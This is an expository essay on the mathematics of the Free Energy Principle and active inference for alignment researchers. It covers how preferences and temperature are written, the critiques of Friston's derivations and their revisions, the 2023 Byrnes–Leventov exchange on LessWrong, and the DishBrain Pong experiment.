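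So temperature can go into the preferences, where it can change which action is best, or into the choice of action, where it only changes how consistently the agent takes the best one. Papers do both. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the inverse temperature belongs to an agent that chooses its actions probabilistically, and the prior preferences are separate. An inverse temperature of 2 is hard to interpret unless the author also says where it goes.

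*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid, Friston and colleagues, 2020) shows when the two ways of writing a goal lead to the same behaviour. It proves that an active inference agent maximises reward if its prior preferences put all their probability on the reward-maximising trajectories, shared equally among them. Christiano's formula gives the same result as β grows without limit. However, the standard active inference scheme scores fixed sequences of actions, while the optimum requires deciding what to do in every situation that might arise on the way. The standard scheme can therefore produce optimal actions, in the paper's sense, only when the agent plans a single step. A newer, recursive scheme called sophisticated inference can produce them over any finite number of steps.

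The choice of P matters a great deal in everyday modelling, but Torresan and colleagues write that how to specify it has received "hardly any attention". They compared four agents in a simple grid world. Each agent had either a hard or a soft goal, which determines how strongly it prefers to reach that goal, and some also had intermediate goals. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how the environment works.

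Suppose a paper gives the utilities in the example and says only that the agent "minimises the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes". Readers could not tell whether the agent chooses A or B. Even if the paper also stated the order, they would still need the temperature. A reader who assumed the usual convention from machine learning or economics might get the opposite action from the one the author intended, and would have no reason to suspect the mistake. A critic could then publish a counterexample to a theory that nobody holds, much as Schwarz may have done with his insect example.

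### The same idea as data compression

Alignment researchers have also arrived at this mathematics without starting from Friston. In his February 2021 LessWrong post *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) used codes to reach a closely related result.

An efficient code uses short strings for common things and long strings for rare ones. Morse code, for example, has one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a model of the world assigns a high probability to there being a house on a certain plot, the best code for that model uses few bits to describe a world with a finished house there and many to describe a world with a pile of lumber. A builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description. Wentworth proposed that optimising anything means reducing the expected number of bits needed to describe the world under a model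 like this.

Wentworth's post has two models. M1 describes how the world will turn out, given what the optimiser does, and corresponds to q. M2 is the model the code is based on and corresponds to P. The optimiser minimises the average of −log P(X|M2) over M1, which is Christiano's expected log probability with the sign changed. Wentworth shows that setting αu(X) + β = log P(X|M2) gives a matching M2 for every utility function u.

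He says plainly that this gives a family of models, one for each positive α. Here α is the inverse temperature, and his β is the normalising constant −ln Z. Someone coming from vV_Vv's comment would find β used with a different meaning, but his version leaves nothing out.

Next he splits the expected description length into the entropy of the outcomes plus a KL divergence. In the example above, using natural logarithms, A's 0.323 is 0.056 of entropy plus 0.267 of divergence, and B's 0.813 is 0.693 plus 0.120. But the post gives the divergence as KL(M2‖M1). Leon Lang, who reviewed the post on LessWrong, thought the order was wrong. The example supports him, since the printed order gives sums of 0.720 and 0.804 instead of 0.323 and 0.813. Lang had also noticed two missing minus signs. Wentworth corrected one of them years after publication, when another reader, XelaP, pointed it out, but he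 did not change the order of the divergence.

Wentworth wanted a simpler statement, that an optimiser just makes the world look like M2. That requires the entropy to be the same whatever the agent does, so that only the divergence varies. He argued that adding variables to the outcome can always achieve this, but Lang said he didn't fully understand how.

In the two-action example, suppose the chance events behind A and B both happen regardless, and the agent only chooses which of them sets the final state. Let the outcome include a record of both events, and let the preferences treat all possible records as equally good. The entropy is now 0.749 for either action. The divergence is 0.960 for A and 1.450 for B, so A is better by 0.49, which is exactly its advantage in expected utility. Minimising KL(q‖P) selects B when the outcome is just the final state and A when the outcome also includes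 the records, even though the agent's goal and temperature are the same. An author therefore also has to say what counts as an outcome.

The alignment researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked about another limit, which is that typical utility functions have no maximum, since there could always be one more paperclip. If U is the number of paperclips, exp(U) adds up to infinity and no Z can turn it into a probability distribution. In 2018 Sennesh had answered a similar question from Kokotajlo by restricting the translation to bounded utilities, but this isn't enough. As Wentworth pointed out, a utility of 1 for every whole number of paperclips is bounded, and exp(U) still adds up to infinity. He suggested leaving the distribution unnormalised and comparing outcomes by how many more or fewer bits each one needs. This works for ranking actions, but "P" is then no longer a probability distribution in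 the ordinary sense.

Wentworth suspected a connection with active inference, and guessed at the end of the post that Friston had probably said all this already, but that "it has yet to be distilled and disseminated to the rest of us". Lang asked whether this was what people who work on predictive processing were talking about, calling it a "noob question". James Fox later commented that the idea was very close to active inference, and the user mattmacdermott set out the correspondence in symbols. According to mattmacdermott, Wentworth's objective is exactly the extrinsic value term of expected free energy, and Friston often builds P by writing down a utility function and exponentiating it.

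Only that term matches. Wentworth's agent has no information-gain term, so in the example it chooses A, while an agent minimising expected free energy with β = 1 chooses B. mattmacdermott's comment included a slide from one of Friston's talks in which Friston makes the same point, that expected free energy without the information term is expected utility.

By then Christiano's formula had been on LessWrong for years, in the comments under a well-known post, so journals and paywalls can't explain why it was hard to find. A comment can clear up a difficulty for the people in the thread without helping later readers much.

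### Translating Beal into Friston

Friston's work was difficult even for a reader who set out to translate it symbol by symbol. Maren wanted to build a new kind of computational engine on his theory, so she had to connect his equations with Matthew Beal's 2003 derivation, which he cites. In *Derivation of the Variational Bayes Equations* (2019), she calls this "somewhat delicate" and offers her technical report as a Rosetta stone.

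Readers have to check what each letter means in each paper. Beal writes y for what someone observes and x for the hidden causes. David Blei and colleagues, in a widely used tutorial, write x for the observations and z for the causes. Friston writes ψ for the hidden causes and s for the sensory states. H can mean enthalpy in thermodynamics and entropy in information theory. Maren found that L stands for two different functions in consecutive lines of one of Friston's equations. Friston calls one term the expected Gibbs energy in a 2013 paper but an internal energy in a paper with two co-authors, and internal energy belongs with a different kind of thermodynamic free energy. Maren advises readers to treat the physics here as a metaphor, because nobody is measuring pressure or volume.

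Her report also shows how easily a translation can go wrong. She is almost certainly mistaken when she says Friston leaves out a summation sign in writing surprise as −ln p(s,a,r), where a and r are the active and internal states. The derivation contains a sum over hidden states, but surprise doesn't depend on them and the weights q add to 1, so the sum disappears, as it did for F in the first section. Beal has a sum in the corresponding place because he is adding separate data points, and Maren seems to have carried it over.

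She also mistakenly describes q as representing the observed data, but a few pages later quotes Beal defining it as a distribution over the hidden variables. Her table of equivalents pairs Beal's observations with Friston's internal states, although Friston had told her privately that they correspond to his sensory states.

Maren's mistakes are her own, and Friston's equation for F is correct as he wrote it, but her mistakes still suggest how hard he is to read. She knew the subject, had the source texts open and could write to Friston, yet the fifth version of her report still got the meanings of some symbols wrong. An alignment researcher with only a weekend to spend would probably do worse.

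### Five words that mislead

Readers know to look up an unfamiliar symbol, but they may not think to check an ordinary word, and some of the most confusing words are ones both fields use constantly. Authors can address this easily. Da Costa and colleagues briefly note that "policy" has conflicting meanings, and write "action sequences" when they mean the active inference sense.

| Word | Usual meaning in alignment theory | Usual meaning in active inference |
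| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | What the agent takes to be true, separate from what it wants | A probability distribution in the agent's model; a "prior belief" may encode a goal |
| Prediction | A forecast, which is good if it is accurate | An expectation, which the agent may make true by acting |
| Surprise | An unexpected event, or the feeling it causes | −ln p(o), the improbability of an observation under the agent's generative model |
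| Preference | A ranking of outcomes or a utility function; doubling it changes nothing | A probability distribution over outcomes; sharpening it can change the agent's choice |
| Policy | A rule that says what to do in each situation | One particular sequence of actions |

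## A core formalism that kept being revised

Friston and his colleagues argue that everything which persists can be described as minimising free energy, but they have changed the definitions in this argument several times since 2013. Someone who has worked through one paper may find that the next defines the boundary of a thing, or the beliefs inside it, differently. The proof that variational free energy bounds surprise may also be hard for a reader without the mathematics, but it doesn't change from paper to paper, and neither does the meaning of "surprise".

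*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the foundations of the FEP, explains why. Its author studied mathematics before working with Friston, and came to see the principle as "a physicist's intuition that did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings", although Friston had made considerable progress towards them.

### The argument of 2013

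In his 2013 article *Life as we know it*, Friston divides the world into four groups of variables. External variables (ψ) describe the environment, and internal variables (λ) describe the inside of a system. The boundary between them, called a Markov blanket, consists of sensory variables (s), which the outside acts on, and active variables (a), which the inside acts on. In a bacterium, the sensory variables might describe the cell's surface and the active variables the protein filaments just beneath it.

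Random noise disturbs the whole system, but in time it settles into a steady state, with a fixed probability distribution p* over its configurations. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, break the rest of the argument into six steps:

1. Write the motion of every variable in terms of the slope of ln p*. The system drifts towards more probable configurations and also circulates among equally probable ones.
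2. Write the motion of the internal and active variables using only the slopes along those same variables.
3. Claim that the internal variables fix a belief q about the external ones, and that the internal and active variables move down the slope of the free energy this belief gives. This is the free energy lemma.
4. Compare steps 2 and 3, and conclude that the KL divergence between q and the correct Bayesian answer has zero slope.
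5. Conclude that the divergence is itself zero, so that q is the correct answer.
6. Interpret the internal variables as having inferred what is going on outside.

The free energy in step 3 is

F = −ln p*(s,a,λ) + KL[q(ψ|λ) ‖ p*(ψ|s,a,λ)]

This has the same form as F in the first section, but with all the non-external variables in place of the observation.

### The counterexamples

Biehl and colleagues looked for counterexamples among linear systems with Gaussian noise, the simplest that meet the assumptions, since a step that fails in these systems cannot hold in general.

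In 2013 Friston defined the boundary between a system and its environment by influence, with internal and external variables not acting on each other directly. Later work, including a long monograph he posted in 2019, defined it by information, so that someone who knows the boundary's state can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither definition implies the other, and said that nobody had acknowledged the difference.

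One of their counterexamples has a single variable of each kind. Each variable drifts back towards zero, and every influence that the first definition allows has a strength of −2/3. The inside and the outside never act on each other, but the published numbers imply a correlation of about 0.15 between them even when both boundary variables are held fixed. The second definition requires this correlation to be 0. It arises because the inside and outside still carry the effects of earlier boundary values, much as two strangers who read the same newspaper may share opinions formed by last week's issue as well as today's. In a second counterexample, the inside and outside do act on each other weakly, with strengths chosen to make the correlation 0.

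Step 2 fails even when both definitions hold, because the motion of the internal variables can also depend on slopes along the sensory ones. An author can assume those terms are zero, but the assumptions in one later version of the argument were so strong that the sensory variables no longer acted directly on the internal ones. Biehl and colleagues questioned whether it still made sense to call them "sensory".

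For step 3, they assumed, as Friston states, that the internal variables alone determine the belief q, and found systems in which no suitable q exists. If q may also depend on the boundary, the lemma is true but trivial, because one can define q as the correct answer.

Step 5 is wrong because a constant divergence need not be zero. Suppose the correct estimate of the outdoor temperature is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a faulty thermometer encodes the same curve centred 10 degrees too high. When the weather changes, both curves move together, so the KL divergence stays at 50. Its slope is zero even though the thermometer is always wrong. Biehl and colleagues constructed a system that meets all the conditions and in which the divergence can be as large as one likes.

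They acknowledge that their counterexamples don't affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy. People who build active inference agents can therefore ignore the dispute, but it matters to anyone who wants to show that every persistent thing performs inference.

### The reply

Biehl and colleagues posted the first version of their critique in January 2020, and Friston, Da Costa and Parr posted a reply, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), the next month. The journal *Entropy* published the critique on 27 February 2021 and the final version of the reply on 19 August 2021. People who followed preprints had both sides within weeks, but those who relied on the journal didn't have both until nineteen months after the critique first appeared.

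They also had to match up the versions, because the 2020 reply refers to seven observations in the critique and the published critique numbers only six. The reply's "observation two" is the published critique's fifth.

Friston and colleagues wrote of the criticisms that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that neither definition of the boundary implies the other. They explained that the FEP applies only when the second definition holds because of the first, which early papers had not made explicit. They called much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission" and set out conditions on the dynamics that are sufficient to produce the right kind of boundary.

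Friston and colleagues did not accept the objection to step 3. They said that the internal states that encode beliefs are averages for a given state of the boundary, not the states at any particular moment. Inference therefore appears only on average, much as a brain's response to a stimulus becomes visible when neuroscientists average many recordings. In their view, the critics had overlooked this by relying on the informal arguments in the 2013 article. This complaint is odd, because the title of the critique's first version named that article as its target.

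The published critique discusses this alternative, which uses the most likely internal state instead of the average. Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples to the lemma don't apply to it, and call it "a different proposal". But the most likely internal state is calculated entirely from the boundary, so they find it unclear why the belief should be attributed to the inside when the boundary already contains the information.

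By this point the two sides agreed on most of the mathematics but not on whether the repaired argument was the same theory. Friston and colleagues suggested that one could read the critique as aimed at early formulations rather than the FEP itself, though they added that the issues were "still fundamental".

On step 5, they said that the size of the gap doesn't matter. Adding a constant to F leaves every slope unchanged, so the variables move the same way whether the constant is 0 or 50. But they also said that nothing guarantees the gap is constant. They therefore made a weaker claim, writing that the FEP "is not claiming that self-organisation to steady-state minimizes variational free energy", only that one can always read such a system as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". The distinction is easy to miss because elsewhere in the same article they say that one can interpret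 the dynamics as minimising variational free energy.

Their own example is a mercury thermometer, whose column height can be read as an inference about the room's temperature. In a thermometer that reads 10 degrees too high, the column moves just as it does in an accurate one. A physicist interested in the motion may see no problem, but a reader who wants to know whether persistent things have accurate beliefs still has no answer.

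### From states to paths

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, by Friston and colleagues, first posted in January 2022, treats the boundary first in terms of steady states, as before, and then in terms of paths, meaning the whole history of each variable over a period. The path treatment, which the paper calls "slightly more straightforward", needs neither a steady state nor the rewriting in step 1. If the inside and outside don't act on each other, their paths are independent given the boundary's path and where everything started.

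In the newspaper example, this means having the complete archive instead of today's front page, which accounts for everything the two readers took from the paper. The four-variable system that failed the steady-state test passes this test.

That article did not replace steady states with paths, and both were still in use in June 2025, when Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston revised their account of the FEP in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They describe the state-based version as a limiting case of the path-based one. Even so, the change was large enough for Roman Leventov to warn LessWrong readers in 2023 against judging the FEP on work from before 2022.

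The 2022 article also deals with steps 3 to 5 by definition. It sets q equal to the correct conditional distribution, so the KL divergence is zero. Biehl and colleagues had described this as the way to make the lemma trivially true, and Friston and his co-authors don't really dispute this, since they call the FEP "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". They also limit the FEP's straightforward application to things with fewer sensory variables than either internal or active ones. Read literally, that excludes the thermometer, which has one of each.

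| Version | What makes a boundary | What encodes the belief | How the belief relates to the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 article | No direct influence between inside and outside | The internal states | Equal, as a supposed consequence |
| 2021 reply | Independence at steady state, given the boundary, because of limited influence | The average internal state, given the boundary | Equal by stipulation, or else approximate |
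| 2022 article | The same, or independence of whole paths | The most likely internal state, given the sensory states | Equal by definition |

### Four formulas for one score

Expected free energy, the score that active inference gives to plans, has a similar history. Some older papers treated it as a counterpart of variational free energy. Champion, Bowman and colleagues write in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that researchers now recognise how different the two are, and that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley's *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* was an early paper to stress this.

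Variational free energy has one definition, from which its other formulas follow, but expected free energy has several formulas and no agreed definition. Champion and colleagues took four of these formulas from the literature and tried two of them as the definition. The formulas differ partly in whether the preferences concern observations or hidden states.

| Formula | If risk over observations is the definition | If risk over states is the definition |
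| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | The definition | Cannot be recovered |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | Equal to it | Cannot be recovered |
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | An upper bound on it | The definition |
| Entropy and expected energy | An upper bound on it | Equal to it |
| Has anyone justified the definition itself? | No | Yes |

The justification in the last column comes from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, and starts from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states. So the definition that gives all four formulas rests on its intuitive appeal, while the one with a justification gives only two.

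Recovering all four also requires the agent's preferences to connect states to observations in the same way as its generative model does. This rules out many goals. In the cat example, the listener wanted 90% purring, but no mixture of rooms gives more than the bedroom's 75%. Solving for the matching preferences over rooms gives 136% for the bedroom and −36% for the kitchen, which are not probabilities. An example from Champion and colleagues gives 200% and −100%.

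The listener can still plan using preferences over sounds, and Champion and colleagues stress that working active inference programs exist. The trouble comes when someone moves between the formulas as if they were interchangeable. Suppose the listener prefers the cat to be in the kitchen 55% of the time and the bedroom 45%. Under the model this corresponds to about 52% purring. The two kinds of risk then favour different rooms:

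| Plan | Risk over rooms plus ambiguity | Risk over sounds plus ambiguity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lure the cat into the kitchen | 1.234 | 0.708 |
| Lure the cat into the bedroom | 1.361 | 0.673 |

Lower is better, so the first score selects the kitchen and the second selects the bedroom, even though the preferences and the model are the same. This is a counterexample to Champion and colleagues' statement that minimising the upper bound also minimises the quantity beneath it. They later leave open whether the choice of formula affects behaviour.

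All four formulas agree if every hidden state produces its own distinctive observation. Champion and colleagues report that Friston and his co-authors reach the same agreement from the FEP for systems with almost no random fluctuations. The ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but Friston and his co-authors keep it in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations. This is a sensible thing to want from an agent, but it doesn't follow from the derivation.

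### What revision costs a critic

Suppose an alignment researcher in 2020 had independently found the mistake in step 5. A defender could have replied that the newer version uses average internal states, and referred the researcher to the 2019 monograph. Friston and colleagues called that monograph the most comprehensive treatment of the FEP, but also said that it had not been through external peer review and contained "at least one technical error". Two years later, a defender could have replied that the argument now uses paths. Each reply might be correct, but the researcher would still have spent weeks checking the wrong version.

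An outsider would struggle to tell an honest defender from an evasive one here, since both would say much the same thing. Biehl and colleagues complained that newer papers cited the 2013 article as if it contained the same theory; they did not object to revision itself. A sentence in each paper listing the earlier claims it withdrew would have saved readers a good deal of work.

People already in the field can follow the revisions more easily. Beren Millidge and Christopher Buckley, who co-wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, also helped Miguel Aguilera write a second technical critique of the FEP, published in 2022. *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) commented on that critique. In the 2022 article on paths, Friston and his co-authors credit Millidge with a better analogy for the FEP than their own.

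Millidge and Buckley also wrote a sympathetic guide with Seth, *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), which calls the FEP "a living theory, subject to internal controversy, change, and revision". They trace about fifteen years of development, from a loose argument about brains resisting disorder in 2006 to the formal treatment of 2013 and after, and say that the intuitions and basic logic have stayed roughly constant since 2013. The main text presents the FEP in its best light and leaves the disputed assumptions to footnotes and an appendix for critical readers.

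This is a reasonable defence. Researchers ought to fix mistakes, and mathematicians used calculus for well over a century before they had a rigorous definition of a limit. But during that time they could check its results against the movements of planets. The claim that every persistent thing performs a kind of inference has no comparable record of independent successes. It depends on the derivation, so changes to the derivation matter more.

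### A map of a mapmaker

Some critics argue that FEP theorists confuse the map with the territory, whichever version of the mathematics they use. In their view, a scientist describes a cell with equations for inference and then concludes that the cell itself infers.

Ramstead and colleagues answer that critics have misunderstood what the FEP is for. They present it as a method for modelling things that behave like models. The scientist's map describes "that part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map", so there are two models, one inside the other, and no confusion between them. They accept that scientists sometimes mistake a model for reality. They also use "belief" in a very minimal sense, in which anything whose states estimate the parameters of a probability distribution holds beliefs, and they suggest that "estimator" might be a better word.

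That is a good answer to someone who thinks the FEP attributes thoughts to bacteria, but it relies on a weaker sense of "inference". Even a thermometer is an estimator in this sense, so knowing that a system is an estimator does little to help an alignment researcher work out whether it has goals it will pursue in new circumstances.

Their other, more ambitious argument connects the FEP to the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the least committal distribution that fits the known constraints. From this they conclude that the FEP gives the best possible model of a thing's internal states, and that the distinction between map and territory is less useful than critics suppose. But they argue "under the assumption that systems model their environments optimally given some constraints", which a critic who doubts that a cell models anything has no reason to accept.

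The 2022 article on paths makes a more modest case for the same reading. It compares the FEP to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist calculate where a particular ball will go but doesn't tell anyone how to throw it. According to the article, the FEP by itself is probably not a useful description, but it becomes a falsifiable theory once someone commits to a specific generative model. A critic who complains that the FEP predicts nothing therefore agrees with the article, and should ask for the generative model instead.

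## The 2023 dispute between Steven Byrnes and Roman Leventov

In early March 2023, Steven Byrnes published a complaint of roughly this kind on LessWrong, *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes is an alignment researcher with a background in physics who studies the brain's algorithms. Roman Leventov, who also wrote about AI safety on the site, replied section by section on 3 March in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Both men accepted that the FEP is a tautology, so no observation could refute it. They disagreed about whether anyone should use it and what would count as a good reason to.

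Byrnes objected to the FEP as a unified theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He did not object to the hypothesis that the human cortex predicts its inputs and corrects its model when it is wrong. That hypothesis could turn out to be false, and he had no objection to it even if the calculations included a term called variational free energy.

### Byrnes's tests

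A tautology can still be useful. Noether's theorem, for example, shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity. Byrnes could prove that a molecule alone in space keeps its angular momentum without mentioning the theorem, but he would end up writing something very like its proof. Other mathematical truths come up only if somebody goes out of their way to mention them. To find out which kind the FEP is, he proposed trying to do without it and seeing whether it kept turning up anyway. Every claim about the brain's algorithms that he had seen so far was easier to discuss without it.

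This is a reasonable test, but the result depends on which vocabulary a person learned first. Byrnes seems aware of this, since he writes "from my perspective" twice in one sentence.

Byrnes tests claims that the free-energy principle (FEP) implies organisms do some particular thing by imagining the simplest possible thing that holds itself together without doing it. In the comments, he applied this test to the claim that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. He argued that an organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn, yet the FEP would still apply to it. Leventov replied that under the FEP even a rock "learns" about its environment, because its temperature is an inference about the temperature outside. This makes the claim true only in the weak sense of "learning" in which a thermometer makes inferences.

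Byrnes also argued that a principle covering both bacteria and people is a poor place to start understanding people. A commenter pointed out that the laws of physics cover both too. Byrnes admitted he had taken "a bit of a cheap shot", but said that the laws of physics determine what happens next from a given starting state, whereas a thing that maintains itself may or may not explore its surroundings or turn on the light in a dark room.

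His most concrete test is a quiz about an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. In active inference terms, the thermostat and heater "predict" a steady temperature and then make the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is a bit sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or through an OR gate, and if the heater can turn on only once an hour. He doesn't give the answers, because he thinks anyone who treats the thermostat as a feedback controller will find them easy. With one thermostat set to 18°C and the other to 22°C, they would be roughly these:

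| Change | What the room does |
| --- | --- |
| Sticky coil | The heater starts late and stops late, so the temperature swings more widely |
| Two thermostats, AND gate | The heater runs only when both call for heat, so the room stays near 18°C |
| Two thermostats, OR gate | The heater runs when either calls for heat, so the room stays near 22°C |
| One start per hour | The room may get quite cold before the heater can start again |

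Someone who began with predictions might draw a bell curve of expected temperatures for each thermostat and multiply the two curves, as Bayesians often do to combine separate sources of information. If the curves are equally wide, this gives 20°C for both gates, which is wrong in each case. A careful modeller would get the right answers by including the gate in the generative model, but would first have to work out what the gate does, which is already the control engineer's method.

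The quiz favours Byrnes, because engineers designed thermostats using the concepts he recommends. Leventov objected that control theory becomes a very incomplete tool for brains and trained neural networks, which nobody designed part by part. When Byrnes asked him about the thermostat, he agreed that describing it as an active inference system was unhelpful, but not that it was incorrect, since he sees active inference as a strict generalisation of feedback control. They still disagreed about whether such a description becomes useful for systems nobody understands.

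Byrnes asked readers to suppose that a lizard's brain runs a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, and argued that RL is then the natural way to describe the lizard. Leventov replied that imposing RL on the lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference. He later admitted that he had "mentally skipped" the supposition. In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote the passage to say that the lizard follows a particular textbook algorithm step by step. The new wording is clearer, but Leventov's post responds to the original wording, which no longer appears in Byrnes's post.

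Byrnes's remaining objections are mostly about prediction. A weather computer produces forecasts, and its makers can correct the model when a forecast fails. A thermostat produces no forecast to correct, and he thinks the word "prediction" loses nearly all its meaning if it covers both. He also argues that the brain can't use one algorithm both to predict and to act, because people can learn from what happened what they should have predicted, but a bad action doesn't reveal what the best action would have been. Leventov answered that a system with two parts can still deserve a description as a whole. In December 2024, Byrnes added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, and said he had never seen an active inference theorist deal with this in a way that made sense to him.

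### What Byrnes had read

In May 2023, Byrnes added a note about his sources. He had relied mainly on five books, most of them for a general audience: Andy Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty*, Jakob Hohwy's *The Predictive Mind*, Mark Solms's *The Hidden Spring*, Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made* and Anil Seth's *Being You*. He had also read blog posts and a number of papers, some by Friston. He thanked Eli Sennesh, who had answered jamii in 2018, and Beren Millidge, co-author of a technical critique of the FEP, for "patiently trying (and perhaps failing)" to explain it to him.

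So Byrnes had help that few outsiders get, and venue can't have been much of an obstacle. The books matter more, because a popular book on the brain has to use the word "prediction" loosely and leaves out most of the derivation. His complaints about loose language are fair criticism of what he calls the "FEP-adjacent literature", but they don't show that the technical papers make the same mistakes. For instance, he complains that this literature sometimes confuses learning within a lifetime with learning by evolution, but his only example is a book by Solms.

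### Leventov's reply

Leventov, relying heavily on the technical literature, concluded that none of Byrnes's objections was both valid and strong. On Noether's theorem, he quoted a long passage from *On Bayesian Mechanics*, a 2023 paper by Ramstead and others, which makes nearly the same comparison as Byrnes. On prediction, he guessed that Byrnes was talking about an old dispute in the philosophy of mind between representationalists, who think a mind works with internal stand-ins for the world, and enactivists, who think cognition lies in what an organism does. He listed five papers on this dispute, said he scarcely understood the literature and had no opinion on it, and then called Byrnes's section "bad philosophy" for failing to define its terms.

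Byrnes had defined prediction "in the normal sense" as producing a signal now that approximates a later one. Leventov was right that philosophers had already written a lot about related questions, and Byrnes cited none of them. But Leventov didn't identify an argument in the five papers that answers Byrnes, so a reader would have to read all five to find out whether there is one.

Leventov's warning against judging the FEP on work from before 2022 has a similar weakness. All five of Byrnes's books came out before then, and Friston and his colleagues had since changed the derivation. However, the changes don't affect the thermostat example, and in the newer work they also accept that the FEP is close to a tautology. Leventov himself quotes three paragraphs of *Being You*, a 2021 book on Byrnes's list, to show Byrnes a perspective he has supposedly missed.

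Leventov is more persuasive on why a very general theory might help with AI. Nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have. Researchers who want a safety method that works for any design need a way to describe goals that doesn't assume one, and "reward" only makes sense for systems that learn from rewards. Byrnes's tests don't address this, because they all concern systems whose workings are known. But Leventov doesn't give an example of a safety result that anyone has reached this way.

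In a major concession, Leventov also says he regards active inference as inspired by the FEP, not derived from it. In the path-based version of the FEP, a system's internal states encode beliefs about its surroundings over the same period, not about the future. An agent that plans needs beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions, and active inference supplies both. Leventov says that much of the FEP literature "papers over" the step from the FEP to active inference. He quotes the sentence in which Friston and his co-authors make that step, and finds it unconvincing intuitively, philosophically and scientifically. He had noticed the problem only recently, however, and thought he might change his mind.

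Byrnes had made a similar point in his comments, that FEP theorists add assumptions without always saying so. It also means that a successful experiment on active inference wouldn't count as support for the FEP. Leventov then called active inference "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, because most agents can't fit all their beliefs into a single consistent probability distribution. He thought it could still be useful, as Newtonian mechanics is.

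Another commenter questioned the one thing Byrnes and Leventov agreed on. Textbooks give a statement and proof of Noether's theorem, but the commenter had spent a good deal of time on the FEP's primary sources without finding anything similar, and asked what could be unfalsifiable without being a mathematical truth.

### Neurons playing Pong

Leventov offered DishBrain as an example of something hard to explain without active inference. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues described this experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They grew mouse and human neurons on electrode-covered chips and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells, and the location and rate of stimulation indicated the ball's position. Activity in different regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

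When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a regular 100 Hz stimulus for a tenth of a second. When it missed, they received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation at 5 Hz, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball. The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15.

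| What controlled the paddle | Sessions |
| --- | --- |
| Mouse neurons | 101, from 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | 138, from 11 cultures |
| Neurons that received no information about the game | 42, from 20 cultures |
| Chips with fluid but no cells | 80, on 6 chips |
| Random noise in a computer simulation | 38, from 3 random seeds |

Only the mouse and human neurons that received information about the game improved significantly. The p-values for average rally length (hits per miss) were about 0.00000005 for the mouse cells and far smaller for the human ones. In the last 15 minutes, both did better than all three control groups. The human neurons had started out worse than the mouse neurons, the empty chips and the simulation, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

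In the comments under Leventov's reply, the LessWrong user tailcalled estimated from the paper's figures and a video that the average rally was about one hit, that the paddle covered almost half the screen, and that the later bars in the chart were only slightly higher than the earlier ones. To tailcalled, this looked at face value like a failed experiment and "statistical spin". Leventov answered that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and had deferred to the results. He linked to a published exchange of letters about the paper but had not read the letters.

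tailcalled's reasoning about chance is sound. A paddle that hits half the time averages exactly one hit per miss. If the average rose from 1.0 to 1.2, to take an invented figure, the paddle would be hitting 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, and nobody watching would say it had mastered Pong. But the controls played with the same paddle and didn't improve. The p-values are evidence that the change was real, and tailcalled's reading of the chart suggests that it was small. Both could be true. tailcalled later said that the study "may very well be a hoax", which goes well beyond anything in those charts.

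There are better reasons for caution. The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, and sessions from one culture aren't independent of each other. The cultures also seemed to start from scratch in each session. According to the article's text, the human neurons significantly outperformed only the simulation on rallies of more than three hits in the later period, but according to a figure caption, they outperformed all three control groups.

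In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback over 486 sessions. Some cultures received the usual stimuli, some received silence instead, and others played on without interruption after a miss. Only the first group improved over time, though the silent group finished ahead of the uninterrupted one. This suggests that feedback matters, but it doesn't show that predictability does, because the stimuli for a hit and a miss also differed in frequency and duration, a problem Byrnes raised in a later comment. Kagan and colleagues also measured how disordered the cells' activity became. As they had predicted, disorder rose after the unpredictable stimulus, but it rose further after silence. They call these results supportive but not conclusive.

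Even if the neurons did learn, Leventov had to show that active inference was the natural explanation. He argued that a uniform culture can be explained only by simulating every connection, which nobody can do even for a worm with 302 neurons, or by a general theory of agency. But he also said that a form of RL would explain the behaviour equally well. Kagan and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation, that regular stimulation strengthens the connections between cells and irregular stimulation disrupts them. They see this as a possible mechanism behind the FEP account, but a neuroscientist could study it without mentioning the FEP, which is enough to meet Byrnes's test.

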